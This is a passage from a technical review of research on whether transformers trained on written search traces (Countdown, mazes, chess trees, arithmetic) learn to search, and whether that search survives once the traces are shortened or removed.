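A* always finds a solution if there is one, so every Searchformer trace ended in success. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on searches that often failed. The task was Countdown, a game in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 with 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. Twelve variants of depth-first and breadth-first search produced 500,000 traces, of which 57 per cent reached the target.

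A 250-million-parameter model trained on these traces solved 51.27 per cent of new problems. A second model, trained on clean solutions to the same problems, solved 25.73 per cent, although its training data contained 500,000 correct solutions and the trace model's contained about 285,000. The trace model's searches did not closely match any of the twelve strategies. The overlap between the states it visited and those each strategy visited ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 is a complete match.

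These traces leave out more than Searchformer's do. They list the available numbers, the operations tried and the jumps back to earlier states, but not the distance estimates the original programs used to decide what to explore. Gandhi and colleagues left the estimates out on purpose, expecting that this would make a model more likely to form its own internal version, which further training could improve. To imitate the traces well, the network has to judge somehow which states are promising. Gandhi and colleagues did not examine the network's internals, so it is unknown whether it computes anything like the original estimates.

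Further training changed how the model searched. Gandhi and colleagues repeatedly retrained one version on its own successful traces, which raised accuracy by about five points. They trained another with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on correctness and length, which raised accuracy by about six points. Both versions visited fewer states on the way to a solution and shifted towards states favoured by an estimate of the distance to the target's factors. The version trained with reinforcement learning also moved further from the original strategies overall.

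This is better evidence than trace length alone because it shows that the model changed where it searched, which is consistent with a better ranking of states. Retraining on successful traces also shortened the search without any explicit preference for short ones, although the model's limit of 4,096 tokens would have excluded the longest successes. The improved models solved about 36 per cent of the training problems in a set on which the original search had failed, and about 4 per cent of a harder set that none of the twelve strategies could solve.

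Gandhi and colleagues do not report how the trace-trained model performs without writing a trace. The results of the model trained on clean solutions cannot be used instead, because that model was never trained on search traces.

### Chess trees of a requested size

Schultz and colleagues studied games in which a search has to allow for an opponent. Their model first learned to read a position and list the legal moves, each with an estimated chance of winning. For chess, it learned these estimates from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Even without writing out a search tree, the 2.7-billion-parameter model played at an estimated Elo rating of 2,923, about the level of a strong grandmaster. Almost none of the positions it met between moves 20 and 50 were in its training data, so it was not just recalling stored moves. A learned mapping from positions to values can evidently do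 much of what might seem to require search.

Schultz and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to write minimax trees. In a minimax search, a program looks ahead a few moves, scores the positions it reaches, and works back from those scores, assuming each player chooses their best move. Each written tree runs depth first and passes the values back up to the starting position. The prompt set how many moves to consider at each position and how far to look ahead. The fine-tuning data was 40 per cent trees and 60 per cent data of the original kind.

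On 5,980 positions from existing games, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6 per cent of the time. Its chess rating rose as the prompt asked for larger trees, up to four moves at each position and two moves ahead. In one example, its first list of values ranked the wrong move highest, but it switched to the only winning move after looking one step further along the three best candidates. The correct shape shows that the model can follow the format, while the rise in rating with tree size is stronger evidence that the written search helps. But a larger tree also gives the network more forward passes, and the rating alone does not separate their effect from that of the tree's content.

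This set-up would make it easy to test the model without traces, because the prompt format allows a depth of zero, at which the model gives its values and a move with no tree. More than half of the fine-tuning data had this form. Comparing the model's depth-zero performance before and after fine-tuning would show whether learning to write trees had improved the values and moves it gives without them. The paper's text reports no depth-zero score for the fine-tuned model. An improvement would not by itself prove that the model searches internally, because training on trees could also have taught it better values for positions.

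### What the trace format leaves to the network

*LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) examined how the format of a trace affects what a network learns by training a small language model on the same searches written in two ways. The plain format gives each move and the resulting state. The numbered format also gives every state a number and names the state from which each move was made, so that a jump back to an earlier branch is explicit. In two-box Sokoban, the model solved 74.8 per cent of puzzles when trained on the plain format and 85.6 per cent when trained on the numbered one.

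In 81 per cent of the plain model's failures, its search had reached the goal, but the model then copied out a wrong plan. With numbered states, this share fell to 54 per cent. So a model that has to reconstruct the search tree in its hidden states often gets it wrong.

Kang and colleagues next used reinforcement learning with a penalty for long searches, so their experiment is a useful parallel to Searchformer's loop. They also trained a comparison system in which the language model only scored one state and move at a time, while an ordinary program ran the search and kept track of the tree. The table shows how many states each system expanded in Sokoban.

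| System | Before the length penalty | After the length penalty | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that scores single moves for a search program | 73.2 | 64.1 | 99.1% |
| Model that writes a trace with numbered states | 73.3 | 52.8 | 89.6% |
| The same model, prevented from making invalid moves | not reported | 54.7 | 98.9% |

In the system with the outside program, the program carries out every step of the search, so no step can disappear from the record. The searches still became about 12 per cent shorter, which means better scores are enough to shorten a search. The scoring network could in principle look a few moves ahead when computing a score, but the result can be explained without this.

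The model that writes its own trace saved more steps than the comparison system, even when it solved nearly as many puzzles. One advantage is that it can read where it has already looked. In a grid-navigation task, Kang and colleagues found that its searches spread out more widely, which suggests that it used the record to avoid searching the same places twice. A model can therefore write far fewer steps by using the text better, without moving any search into its layers.

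One result from the navigation task is mild evidence against silent exploration. When the training traces left out moves that ran into a wall, neither format produced a model that could search validly. Kang and colleagues suspect that the omissions hid why the remaining steps came in the order they did. This small network apparently could not learn by imitation to reject even one-step dead ends without writing them down. Searchformer's shortening started from a model that already searched well, so the difficulty may not apply there.

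A full record of the search can also mislead a model. Whether a partial solution can still succeed depends only on its current state, but *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) reports that the route taken to that state also influences the decision in transformers trained on complete backtracking traces. It proposes a fixed attention mask that restricts the decision to information about the current state. This is compatible with the benefit that Kang and colleagues found, because the history helps a model choose where to search next, even though it is irrelevant to whether a given branch can still succeed.

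In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the program surrounding the model shortens the trace. When the model writes a backtrack command, the program replaces the failed branch with a brief note of what went wrong. The model no longer has the failed steps in its text, but it still relies on the written note to avoid repeating the mistake. *ChainSearch* (2026) describes a model that learned to solve arithmetic puzzles from A* traces but made arithmetic errors and wrote inconsistent states. The remedy was to train it first on random explorations that had to follow the rules but didn't have to reach the target. Evidently, the model had to learn to make valid moves separately from learning to choose good ones.

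In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model chooses its next step as the original algorithm would, which none of the results above shows. They trained eight-layer transformers to imitate several search algorithms on trees whose branches and estimated values came from the environment. The transformers closely matched the algorithms on measures such as how often they found the best goal and how quickly. The researchers then gave a transformer and the algorithm it imitated the same partial search and compared the probabilities each assigned to every possible next state.

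The probabilities nearly agreed for algorithms that pick directly from the frontier, but differed considerably for those that walk down from the root to decide where to explore, even though overall performance was the same. Kim, Zeng and colleagues give two reasons. Some of the differences are harmless because the order of certain steps does not affect the result. The training traces also recorded only the state finally chosen, so the network had to do the whole walk from the root in a single step. Their theoretical construction for these algorithms writes out the walk and needs 12 layers, compared with three for picking from the frontier.

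The same comparison could be made for Searchformer by computing which states A* might close next at each point in a shortened trace and measuring how much probability the model gives them. This would show whether the model learned a rule for breaking ties or a new ranking of states, but not whether a new ranking came from a cue or from silent lookahead.

### Distilling self-play search into a language model

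The methods so far train a model to write out a search and then perhaps to shorten it. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, used searches as teaching material without asking the model to reproduce them. They trained expert programs to play four board games against themselves. For each move, an expert ran 50 simulations of how the game might continue. A converter turned the result into a short text that gave the chosen move, usually an alternative move as well, and the consequences of each on the board.

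They tried two ways of teaching from these texts. In ordinary fine-tuning, the language model learned to write the texts. In the other method, the model saw only the board and wrote its own reasoning, while a frozen copy that had also read the expert's text supplied the target probabilities for each next token. This taught the model to reason as if it had seen the search. It had no access to search results when it played.

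On 15 games held out of training, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate from 15 to 20 per cent, while the second method raised it to 45 per cent. Molfetta and colleagues also ran a control in which the training texts came from a rule-based bot that did no search. Trained on these texts with the second method, the model reached 35 per cent, so two thirds of the improvement did not depend on search in the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two sources gave identical win rates. For Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, the search texts gave a win rate about seven points higher. The search texts seem to help some models, but by less than the rise from 15 to 45 per cent suggests.

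To test whether the trained model had learned to choose moves as the experts did, Molfetta and colleagues ran a new search on the positions it faced. The model won more often when its moves had high search values and matched the search's top-ranked move, which they call "a behavioral signature of distillation". But a model that had learned to judge positions well directly would show the same agreement, just as the chess model performed well even before it wrote any trees. The trained model also still writes out its reasoning before each move, so any comparison of moves may happen in that text rather than in its hidden states.

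## Do the written steps do the work they describe?

A search can move from the text into the hidden states only if the model was carrying it out in the text. A model that writes "C, dead end, back to S" and then correctly answers B may have used that line to choose B, or it may have chosen B some other way and written the line in imitation of its training data. In the second case, deleting the trace removes no search, and any search found in the hidden states afterwards did not come from the text.

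### Two heads that search by reading the record

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, start a small transformer at the root of a hidden tree. Every internal node has k children, and one leaf is the goal. At each step the model is told only which node it is at and whether that node is internal, a wrong leaf or the goal. It then moves down to a child or up to the parent. Repeating a move from the same node ends the episode, and the only reward is for reaching the goal.

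Two attention heads are enough to solve this by depth-first search in random order. One head looks through the record for earlier visits to the current node, collects the moves made from there, and lowers their scores. The other reads the labels, raising the score of "up" at a wrong leaf and lowering it at an internal node. If the model has already tried m children of an internal node, the scores are roughly

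tried child: q/k − p/m  untried child: q/k  up: −q

where p and q are the strengths of the two heads. The penalty is divided by m because attention averages over the moves it finds. The table works this out for three children, with p = 60 and q = 9 chosen for illustration.

| Where the model is | Tried child | Untried child | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal node, nothing tried | none | 3 | −9 |
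| Internal node, one child tried | −57 | 3 | −9 |
| Internal node, two children tried | −27 | 3 | −9 |
| Internal node, all three tried | −17 | none | −9 |
| Wrong leaf | none | −3 (illegal move) | 9 |

The model moves back up the tree only from a wrong leaf or from a node whose children it has already tried. Yang and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning can produce this mechanism from weights that all start at zero, without any demonstrations. Training on trees one level deep taught the model to leave wrong leaves and avoid repeats, but it still tended to get stuck at internal nodes whose children it had already tried, because the penalty p in the table was too small. Training the weights that produce this penalty further, on trees two levels deep, was enough for the model to succeed on deeper trees. The proof relies on this staged training and on a simplified transformer with most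 attention weights fixed at zero.

Both heads take their input from the record of past moves. Without it, the model cannot tell a second visit to a node from the first, so after returning from a dead end it might go straight back in. The depth-first transformer that Ma and Sojoudi constructed also depends on such a record. They calculated that exact depth-first search on N vertices requires N bits of memory, because it has to distinguish 2^N possible sets of visited vertices. A large model's hidden state can hold that much for a small graph, so storage alone does not rule out the model keeping the record internally.

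The transformer could use one part of the learned search without the written record. When some branches are more likely to hold the goal and the reward shrinks with every step, the best policy tries those branches first. Yang and colleagues showed that the transformer can store this order as fixed scores in its weights. On its own, that ranking would be a direct heuristic for picking a branch.

The record in this task is also unusually reliable because the environment supplies the labels. A model that writes its own search trace has to label the dead ends itself, and it can mislabel them.

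### Mazes solved with another maze's trace

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested how much a correct trace matters. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on A* traces in Searchformer's format. Each training set had 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 squares. Wilson's algorithm generated one set, with exactly one route between any two open squares in each maze. The other set had randomly placed walls, as in the Searchformer experiments.

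A checking program replayed every trace the models wrote, keeping its own frontier and closed set. It rejected a trace at the first illegal step, such as closing a square that was not on the frontier, or if the trace led to a different plan from the one the model gave. It did not check that each closed square had the lowest f, so a valid trace is a legal search but not necessarily an A* search.

The model trained on Wilson mazes solved 79.9 per cent of new ones, and 97.7 per cent of its correct plans came with valid traces. For random-wall mazes, the figures were 56.2 and 81.1 per cent. In a separate experiment, the training set consisted of Wilson mazes with A* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9 per cent of correct plans had valid traces, but only 51.8 per cent did on mazes needing 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues also found correct plans with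 invalid traces in the original Searchformer models.

An invalid trace may still help a model solve the maze, since one illegal line among thousands doesn't necessarily make the rest useless. The stronger test was to train new models on the same mazes and plans, but pair each maze with a trace from a different one. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved. Neither training set included the cave-like mazes, which have open chambers and loops.

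| Training data | Wilson mazes | Random walls | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solutions only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did at least as well as the others on all three kinds of maze. They still did better on the random-wall mazes when Valmeekam and colleagues changed the starting weights, and shuffling the traces differently gave nearly the same accuracy.

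A trace about a different maze cannot record progress on the one being solved, so the swapped models must find the route in their hidden states. They could do this while writing the irrelevant trace, since each token adds a forward pass that can attend to the maze, or while writing the plan. This is good evidence that a lot of computation can happen outside the content of the text. We don't know what kind of computation the models perform, because nobody examined their internals.

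It also does not show that the models trained on correct traces ignored them. Their lower accuracy could even be a sign that they relied on the traces, because mistakes in a model's own trace can harm it only if it uses the content. Malformed text was the first error in 31 per cent of the outputs of the model trained on correct random-wall traces, but in only 4 per cent for its swapped counterpart.

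Another result fits this explanation. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell as the swapped share rose, then recovered as it approached 100 per cent. They conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. But the same curve would appear if a model could learn either to rely on the trace or to ignore it, and mixed data interfered with learning either.

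Reinforcement learning further weakened the link between trace and plan. It raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct random-wall traces from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. Researchers who shorten or remove traces after this kind of training may be starting with traces that no longer describe a legal search.

### When the content of a trace matters

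Mazes may be a poor test of whether a model needs its trace. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. After training on solutions alone, it solved 99.7 per cent of new ones, so it did not need the trace. It solved 98.0 per cent with swapped traces and 100 per cent with correct ones. On another type of maze, with long corridors, it solved 99.3 per cent with correct traces, 78.2 per cent with solutions alone and 76.6 per cent with swapped traces, so traces helped there only when their content was relevant. On cave-like mazes, however, the solution-only model did best.

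In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on arithmetic word problems. Two of the researchers had also worked on the maze study. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, and a program can check every step of a solution. The team trained small transformers on problems needing up to 15 operations and also tested them on longer ones. For some models, they scrambled the tokens in the first part of each trace, so the names and numbers were still present but unreadable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

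| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

With swapped traces, the model solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but its accuracy fell steadily on longer problems until it was close to guessing. To solve the long problems, it needed written steps about the problem itself. It did slightly worse than the model with no trace, so the extra forward passes didn't help by themselves.

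The difference from the mazes may come from the form of the answer. A maze plan has many tokens, and the model can do some of the computation as it writes each one. The answer to a word problem is a single number, so the model has to do all the computation before writing it.

Written steps can be useful without being a correct derivation, however. Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences did no harm, even though the checker rejected every resulting trace. When the model was trained only on correct traces, 31.6 per cent of its correct answers to 23-operation problems still came with an invalid trace, often because a step used the wrong quantities. *State over Tokens* (2025) interprets the tokens as carrying the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, and the network may use them differently from how a reader would. Experiments on multiplication and dynamic programming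 in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) support a similar view, since keeping only the numbers and symbols in the written steps had little effect on accuracy.

The most direct way to find out whether a model's answer depends on its written steps is to change them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gave a model complete but wrong reasoning for ten addition problems that it could solve unaided, and the model repeated the wrong answer on all ten. The text can therefore override what the network would have computed alone, at least in arithmetic. The maze experiments lack this test, but it would be simple to edit a valid trace so that it leads to a different route and check whether the model's plan takes that route.

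Several of the maze researchers argue more broadly, in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026), against treating traces as a view of the model's thinking. They object in particular to interpreting Searchformer's shorter traces as a sign of a better algorithm than A*. Their claim is about what a human reader can learn from a trace, and they exempt research into how the tokens help the model. Their argument therefore doesn't settle whether a search can be internalized, because that depends on how the tokens help the model.

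### Right arithmetic, wrong verdicts

In the maze experiments, a model could succeed without a correct trace. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) studied puzzles on which a trained model wrote what looked like a search but almost always failed. Each puzzle gives a few equations in which symbols stand for digits. The solver must work out which digit each symbol represents, which operation each operator sign represents, and whether the numbers are written backwards. The solver can't work out the code from any single column of digits, so the natural method is to guess, check the guess against all the equations, and backtrack.

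Patel's backtracking program solved 71 per cent of the puzzles. Patel then wrote its procedure out as text and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-3-Nano, to reproduce it. Patel tried eleven ways of writing the trace, as well as reinforcement learning and training on the model's own successes, but accuracy stayed between 1 and 7 per cent.

In an audit of 7,566 lines from 100 outputs, the arithmetic on lines that ruled candidates in or out was right 97 to 100 per cent of the time. But the decision to keep or drop the candidate followed from that arithmetic only 16 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the type of line. In one output, the model needed a product ending in 4, correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and concluded on the same line that nothing matched.

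Patel calls this "verdict-as-token". In the training data, each verdict follows a correct piece of search, so the model can learn the phrase and its usual position without learning the condition that justifies it. When the model writes on its own, it produces the phrase whether or not the condition holds. The model also lost track of what it had tried. In one version of the experiment, 69 per cent of outputs repeated an earlier attempt, the mistake that the first of Yang and colleagues' heads prevents.

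Patel tested whether the search was the obstacle by putting the digit code in the prompt and retraining the model. Accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 0.03 to 0.57. With half the code, it was only 0.05. The model could evidently do most of the remaining work once it no longer had to find the code. But revealing the code also makes the puzzle much easier in general, so the result does not show that search is uniquely hard to learn.

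The puzzles came from a public competition with eight other types of task, and the winning team did better by moving most of the search out of the text. The team listed in advance 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols that an equation can have, along with the digits and operations that could produce each one. The model memorized this list, and for each puzzle it recalled the candidates for one equation and checked them against the others. The team scored 0.92 across all the tasks, compared with 0.85 for Patel's best entry on the public ranking.

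Patel's conclusion that models can learn memorization and verification this way, but not search, is too strong even for the winning entry. That model checked its recalled candidates by a short depth-first search in the text, and generating candidates from memory, testing them and rejecting some is still search, though a much smaller one. On another task in the competition, finding a rule that transforms strings of bits, the model improved from 0.53 to 0.68 by training on its own successful searches. Training on traces that Patel wrote by hand, which included the right rule but didn't show how to find it, gave about 0.05. Gandhi and colleagues also showed that a small model trained from scratch on search traces can solve about half of new Countdown problems.

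This is a single author's study of one benchmark, with one training run per setting and only 42 puzzles in the test that revealed the code. Patel got similarly low scores from three other fine-tuned models, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to Nemotron. But the fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights, and every output had to fit in 7,680 tokens. The two larger models in the study received no training and attempted only 20 puzzles each. The results are therefore weak evidence about stronger models with higher output limits.

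The audit is still valuable because it detects when a model imitates the form of a search without making the decisions. If someone removed that model's trace and then found no search in its hidden states, this would not show that a shortcut had replaced the search, because the model had not been performing the search before.

### One search state, many histories

Training on complete traces can itself make it harder to learn when to backtrack. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, use a puzzle with three variables, each true or false, and four conditions:

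- at least one of v₁, v₂ and v₃ is true;
- v₁ and v₂ are not both true;
- v₁ is false, v₂ is true, or v₃ is false;
- v₁ is true, v₂ is false, or v₃ is false.

If the search first sets v₁ to true, the second condition forces v₂ to be false. Setting v₃ to true then breaks the third condition, so the search has to backtrack and set v₃ to false, which satisfies everything. A search that set v₃ to true first and v₁ second would run into the same contradiction, and the right decision would be the same.

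Training a transformer to predict the next line of a trace doesn't necessarily teach it to check the current state. The earlier lines also help predict what the solver did next, for instance because the solver tries variables in a fixed order. The network can use such patterns instead, but they stop working when the same state comes up after a different history.

Phua and colleagues tested this on larger puzzles of the same kind, with 50 variables. A small transformer chose each move, and an ordinary program worked out the consequences and wrote down the resulting state. Across 28,420 pairs of identical states with different histories, the transformer preferred the same move in only 71 per cent of pairs. It solved 16.5 per cent of puzzles when given the whole trace, and 4.8 per cent when given only the problem and the current state.

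They then trained the same network on the same traces with an attention mask that hid all earlier steps. It now ranked the same move higher in every pair and solved 93.4 per cent of puzzles from the current state alone, which already contained the information needed for the decision.

Models also have difficulty when the state is scattered through the trace. To determine whether it has visited all k children of a node, a model may have to find k separate entries. If it finds each one with probability r, it finds them all with probability r^k. For r = 0.99 and 64 children, that is about 53 per cent. Phua and colleagues measured a decline of roughly this shape, and fixed it by listing the visited children again at each step.

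The masked transformer needed the current state, including which alternatives the search had already tried, but not the steps that led to it. A search inside the hidden states would not have to preserve the whole trace either, but it would have to do what the program did in these experiments, which was to update the state and expose each contradiction before the transformer decided whether to backtrack. Phua and colleagues tried to train a model to recognize dead ends before any contradiction had appeared, which requires looking ahead, but they got no benefit.

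## How well do models perform once the written steps are removed?

Researchers have removed the written steps in two ways. Some train a model on traces with random parts missing, so that it learns to answer with or without a trace. Others start with a model that writes every step and gradually delete the steps during training. Models trained either way can answer directly with much higher accuracy than models trained on answers alone. But the main tests of gradual removal used arithmetic, which involves no search, so the evidence on search traces comes mostly from random removal.

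### Dropping parts of the trace at random

*Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) kept Searchformer's architecture, puzzles and A* traces, but each time a maze came up in training, the training program picked one of five versions of its trace. The table shows these versions for the earlier five-edge graph, whose full trace has eleven lines before the plan.

| Deleted | What is left on the example graph | Probability for mazes |
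|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All eleven lines | 0.45 |
| All "close" lines | Six "create" lines with their costs | 1/6 |
| "Close" lines and all costs | create S, A, B, C, D, G | 1/6 |
| The same, plus a random 30% of "create" lines | For instance, create S, B, C, G | 1/6 |
| The whole trace | Nothing | 0.05 |

Deleting the "close" lines loses little information, because C appears only after the search has expanded A. Deleting the costs hides why the search expanded A before B. If some "create" lines are deleted too, a vertex can appear without the vertex that led to it.

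In this format, a trace begins with the word "create" and a plan begins with "plan", so a user can choose between them by supplying one of these words as a control token. After "plan", the model gives its route without writing a trace first. Su and colleagues call this fast mode.

Su and colleagues tested models with 15 million parameters on 1,000 new mazes of each size. On 30 × 30 mazes, Dualformer's fast mode, which omits the trace, found an optimal plan in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for a solution-only model of the same size. The gap was smaller on 15 × 15 mazes, where the figures were 92 and 72 per cent. Dualformer did better with a trace, reaching 97.6 per cent on the largest mazes. But even with a trace, a version trained on mazes with 30 to 50 per cent walls solved none of those with 10 or 20 per cent. Su and colleagues suspect that the shorter descriptions of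 these emptier mazes caused the failure.

### One optimal plan in 64

As in the Searchformer results, one optimal plan among 64 samples counts as a success, which favours models that vary their answers. A model with a 2.5 per cent chance of finding an optimal plan on each attempt would succeed on 80 per cent of mazes, since 1 − 0.975⁶⁴ ≈ 0.80. A model that gave the same answer 64 times and was right on 30 per cent of mazes would score 30 per cent, although its first answer would be right twelve times as often. Dualformer's answers vary much more than the solution-only model's. On the largest mazes, its fast mode found an average of 18.2 different valid plans per maze, compared with 1.9 for the solution-only model.

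A stricter measure requires at least three of 64 sampled plans to be optimal. Fast mode achieved this on 66 per cent of the largest mazes and the solution-only model on 26 per cent. The hypothetical model with a 2.5 per cent chance of producing an optimal plan on each attempt would succeed on only about 22 per cent, so fast mode does not have the same 2.5 per cent chance on every maze. Three plans are still less than 5 per cent of the 64 samples, and Su and colleagues do not report how often a single answer is optimal.

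They do give a score meant to average over all 64 samples, in which an invalid plan counts as 0 and a valid one counts as the cost of the best plan divided by its own cost. Fast mode scored 0.906 and the solution-only model 0.500, but both figures are higher than this definition allows. In fast mode, only 85.7 per cent of mazes had three or more valid plans, and each of the others could contribute at most 2/64, so the score could not exceed about 0.86. By the same reasoning, the solution-only model's limit is 0.48. Su and colleagues may have computed the score on different samples or in some other way, so the share of mazes with three or more valid plans is safer evidence.

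They report single answers only for mathematics problems, where they fine-tuned two language models on solutions with some steps randomly missing. Direct answers improved only slightly. Mistral-7B rose from 9.6 per cent to between 11.0 and 11.8 per cent, depending on how many steps were missing, and Llama-3-8B rose from 13.1 to at most 13.8 per cent.

### What the maze model gained from traces

Only one training example in twenty had no trace at all, so Dualformer was trained on direct answers far less than the solution-only model was. Its better results in fast mode must therefore come from something it learned with the help of traces. The partial traces mattered too. Su and colleagues trained other models on different mixtures of complete traces and bare solutions, and these models did worse than Dualformer in both modes on every task.

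Dualformer may not have learned to search. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models did at least as well when trained on traces from other mazes as on correct ones, so a trace can help for reasons unrelated to its content. Training a Dualformer on swapped traces with parts removed would show whether fast mode depends on having seen real searches, but nobody has done this. Su and colleagues also scored plans without checking the traces before them, so it is unclear how often the model's written searches are valid.

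Randomly skipping steps during training can also help a model that still writes out its steps. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained models with about a million parameters to find the deepest path in a tree by writing out each step of pruning it. When they randomly skipped 15 per cent of the steps during training, accuracy on tree depths missing from the training data rose from 85 to 95 per cent if the missing depths were chosen at random, and from 55 to 67 per cent if they were the greatest depths. Skipping steps made little difference on a second task with shorter traces. It may teach a model to do slightly more in each forward pass, but the model still depended on its written steps. When Valle and Reid replaced the content of the steps with dots, accuracy on the deepest-path task fell below 10 per cent.

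### Copying a teacher's hidden states

Before Dualformer, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, had tried to move written steps into a network's layers directly. (A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its answer.) They began with a teacher model trained to write such steps. If the teacher has L layers and writes T tokens of steps, its hidden states form a grid of L × T vectors. Deng and colleagues kept one vector per layer, moving diagonally through the grid. From layer l they took the vector at token

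t = min(⌊1 + Δ(l − 1)⌋, T)

where Δ is the number of tokens to advance per layer and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Training had three stages:

1. A student model learned to give the answer with these vectors inserted into its own layers, just after the problem.
2. Another network, the emulator, learned to predict the vectors from the problem alone.
3. The student received the emulator's predictions in place of the teacher's vectors, and the two networks trained together on the final answer.

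Accuracy depended on which vectors were used. On products of two four-digit numbers, the diagonal gave 100 per cent validation accuracy. Taking every layer's vector at the first token of the steps gave 29.9 per cent, about the same as training without steps, presumably because the teacher had computed very little by then.

GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer language model from 2019, multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 96 per cent of the time with this method and 2 per cent of the time after training on answers alone. The 12-layer GPT-2 Small reached only 10 per cent. Deng and colleagues suggested that it might have too few layers, but a later method raised the same model's accuracy to 95 per cent.

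The third stage made the internal states harder to interpret. Before this stage, Deng and colleagues could translate the emulator's predictions on grade-school word problems into words that resembled the teacher's steps, but accuracy was only 9.4 per cent. After the emulator and student had trained together, accuracy rose to 21.9 per cent, but the translation no longer made sense. Training only the student in this stage raised accuracy to just 13.0 per cent. The system therefore did best when its internal states could differ from the teacher's, and it may have learned a different method from the one the teacher wrote out.

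### Deleting the steps one token at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced all this with a simpler procedure called stepwise internalization. A single model first learns to write every step, and training then deletes the steps from the left. For 12 × 34, the written steps are 48 + 360, and the model handles all numbers with their digits reversed:

```
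all steps:       2 1 × 4 3 =  8 4 + 0 6 3  =  8 0 4
three deleted:   2 1 × 4 3 =        0 6 3  =  8 0 4
all deleted:     2 1 × 4 3 =               =  8 0 4
```

If x is the problem, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the steps and y is the answer, the loss after s deletions is

−log P(zₛ₊₁ … zₘ, y | x)

so training rewards the model for predicting whatever steps remain, followed by the answer. The number of deletions rises steadily according to

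s(t) = ⌊Δt/T⌋

where t counts training updates, T is the number of updates in one pass through the data, and Δ is now the number of tokens to delete per pass. In the multiplication experiments Δ was 8, so deleting the 246 tokens of a nine-digit multiplication took about 31 passes.

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, and training tended to collapse. Deng and colleagues used two remedies. The first, removal smoothing, occasionally deletes a few extra tokens, so that the model trains on some examples of the next stage before that stage begins. The probability of deleting o extra tokens is proportional to e^(−4o), so 98 per cent of the time none are deleted. The second remedy clears the optimizer's record of past gradients at every deletion. The optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, uses this record to scale its adjustments, and the record becomes misleading when the task changes.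 On seven-digit multiplication, accuracy fell to zero at one point even with both remedies, then recovered. When either remedy was left out, accuracy never fully recovered.

The table gives the share of correct final answers. The word problems come from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school mathematics.

| Task and model | Writes all steps | Steps deleted gradually | Teacher's states copied | Trained on answers alone |
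|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digits, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| 5 × 5 digits, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 7 × 7 digits, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.95 | not reported | 0.00 |
| 9 × 9 digits, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.99 | not reported | 0.00 |
| Word problems, GPT-2 Small | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Word problems, GPT-2 Medium | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Word problems, Phi-3 3.8B | 0.74 | 0.31 | not reported | 0.28 |
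| Word problems, Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.51 | not reported | 0.38 |

The multiplication results are strong but not robust. A second nine-digit run, identical except for its random seed, failed when all the steps were removed. With 11-digit numbers, removing all the steps also failed, but a model with only some steps removed was still more than 70 per cent accurate and ran four times as fast as one that wrote every step. On word problems, Mistral 7B recovered less than half of the benefit of written steps, and Phi-3 recovered almost none.

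GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, far fewer than the written steps, so it cannot be carrying out those steps one layer at a time. It still gets an extra forward pass for each digit of the answer, and starting with the lowest digit lets it do some of the computation as it writes. Multiplication also follows a fixed procedure with no alternatives to compare, so this success does not show that a model can still search once its written steps are removed.

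### Which steps can a model learn to skip?

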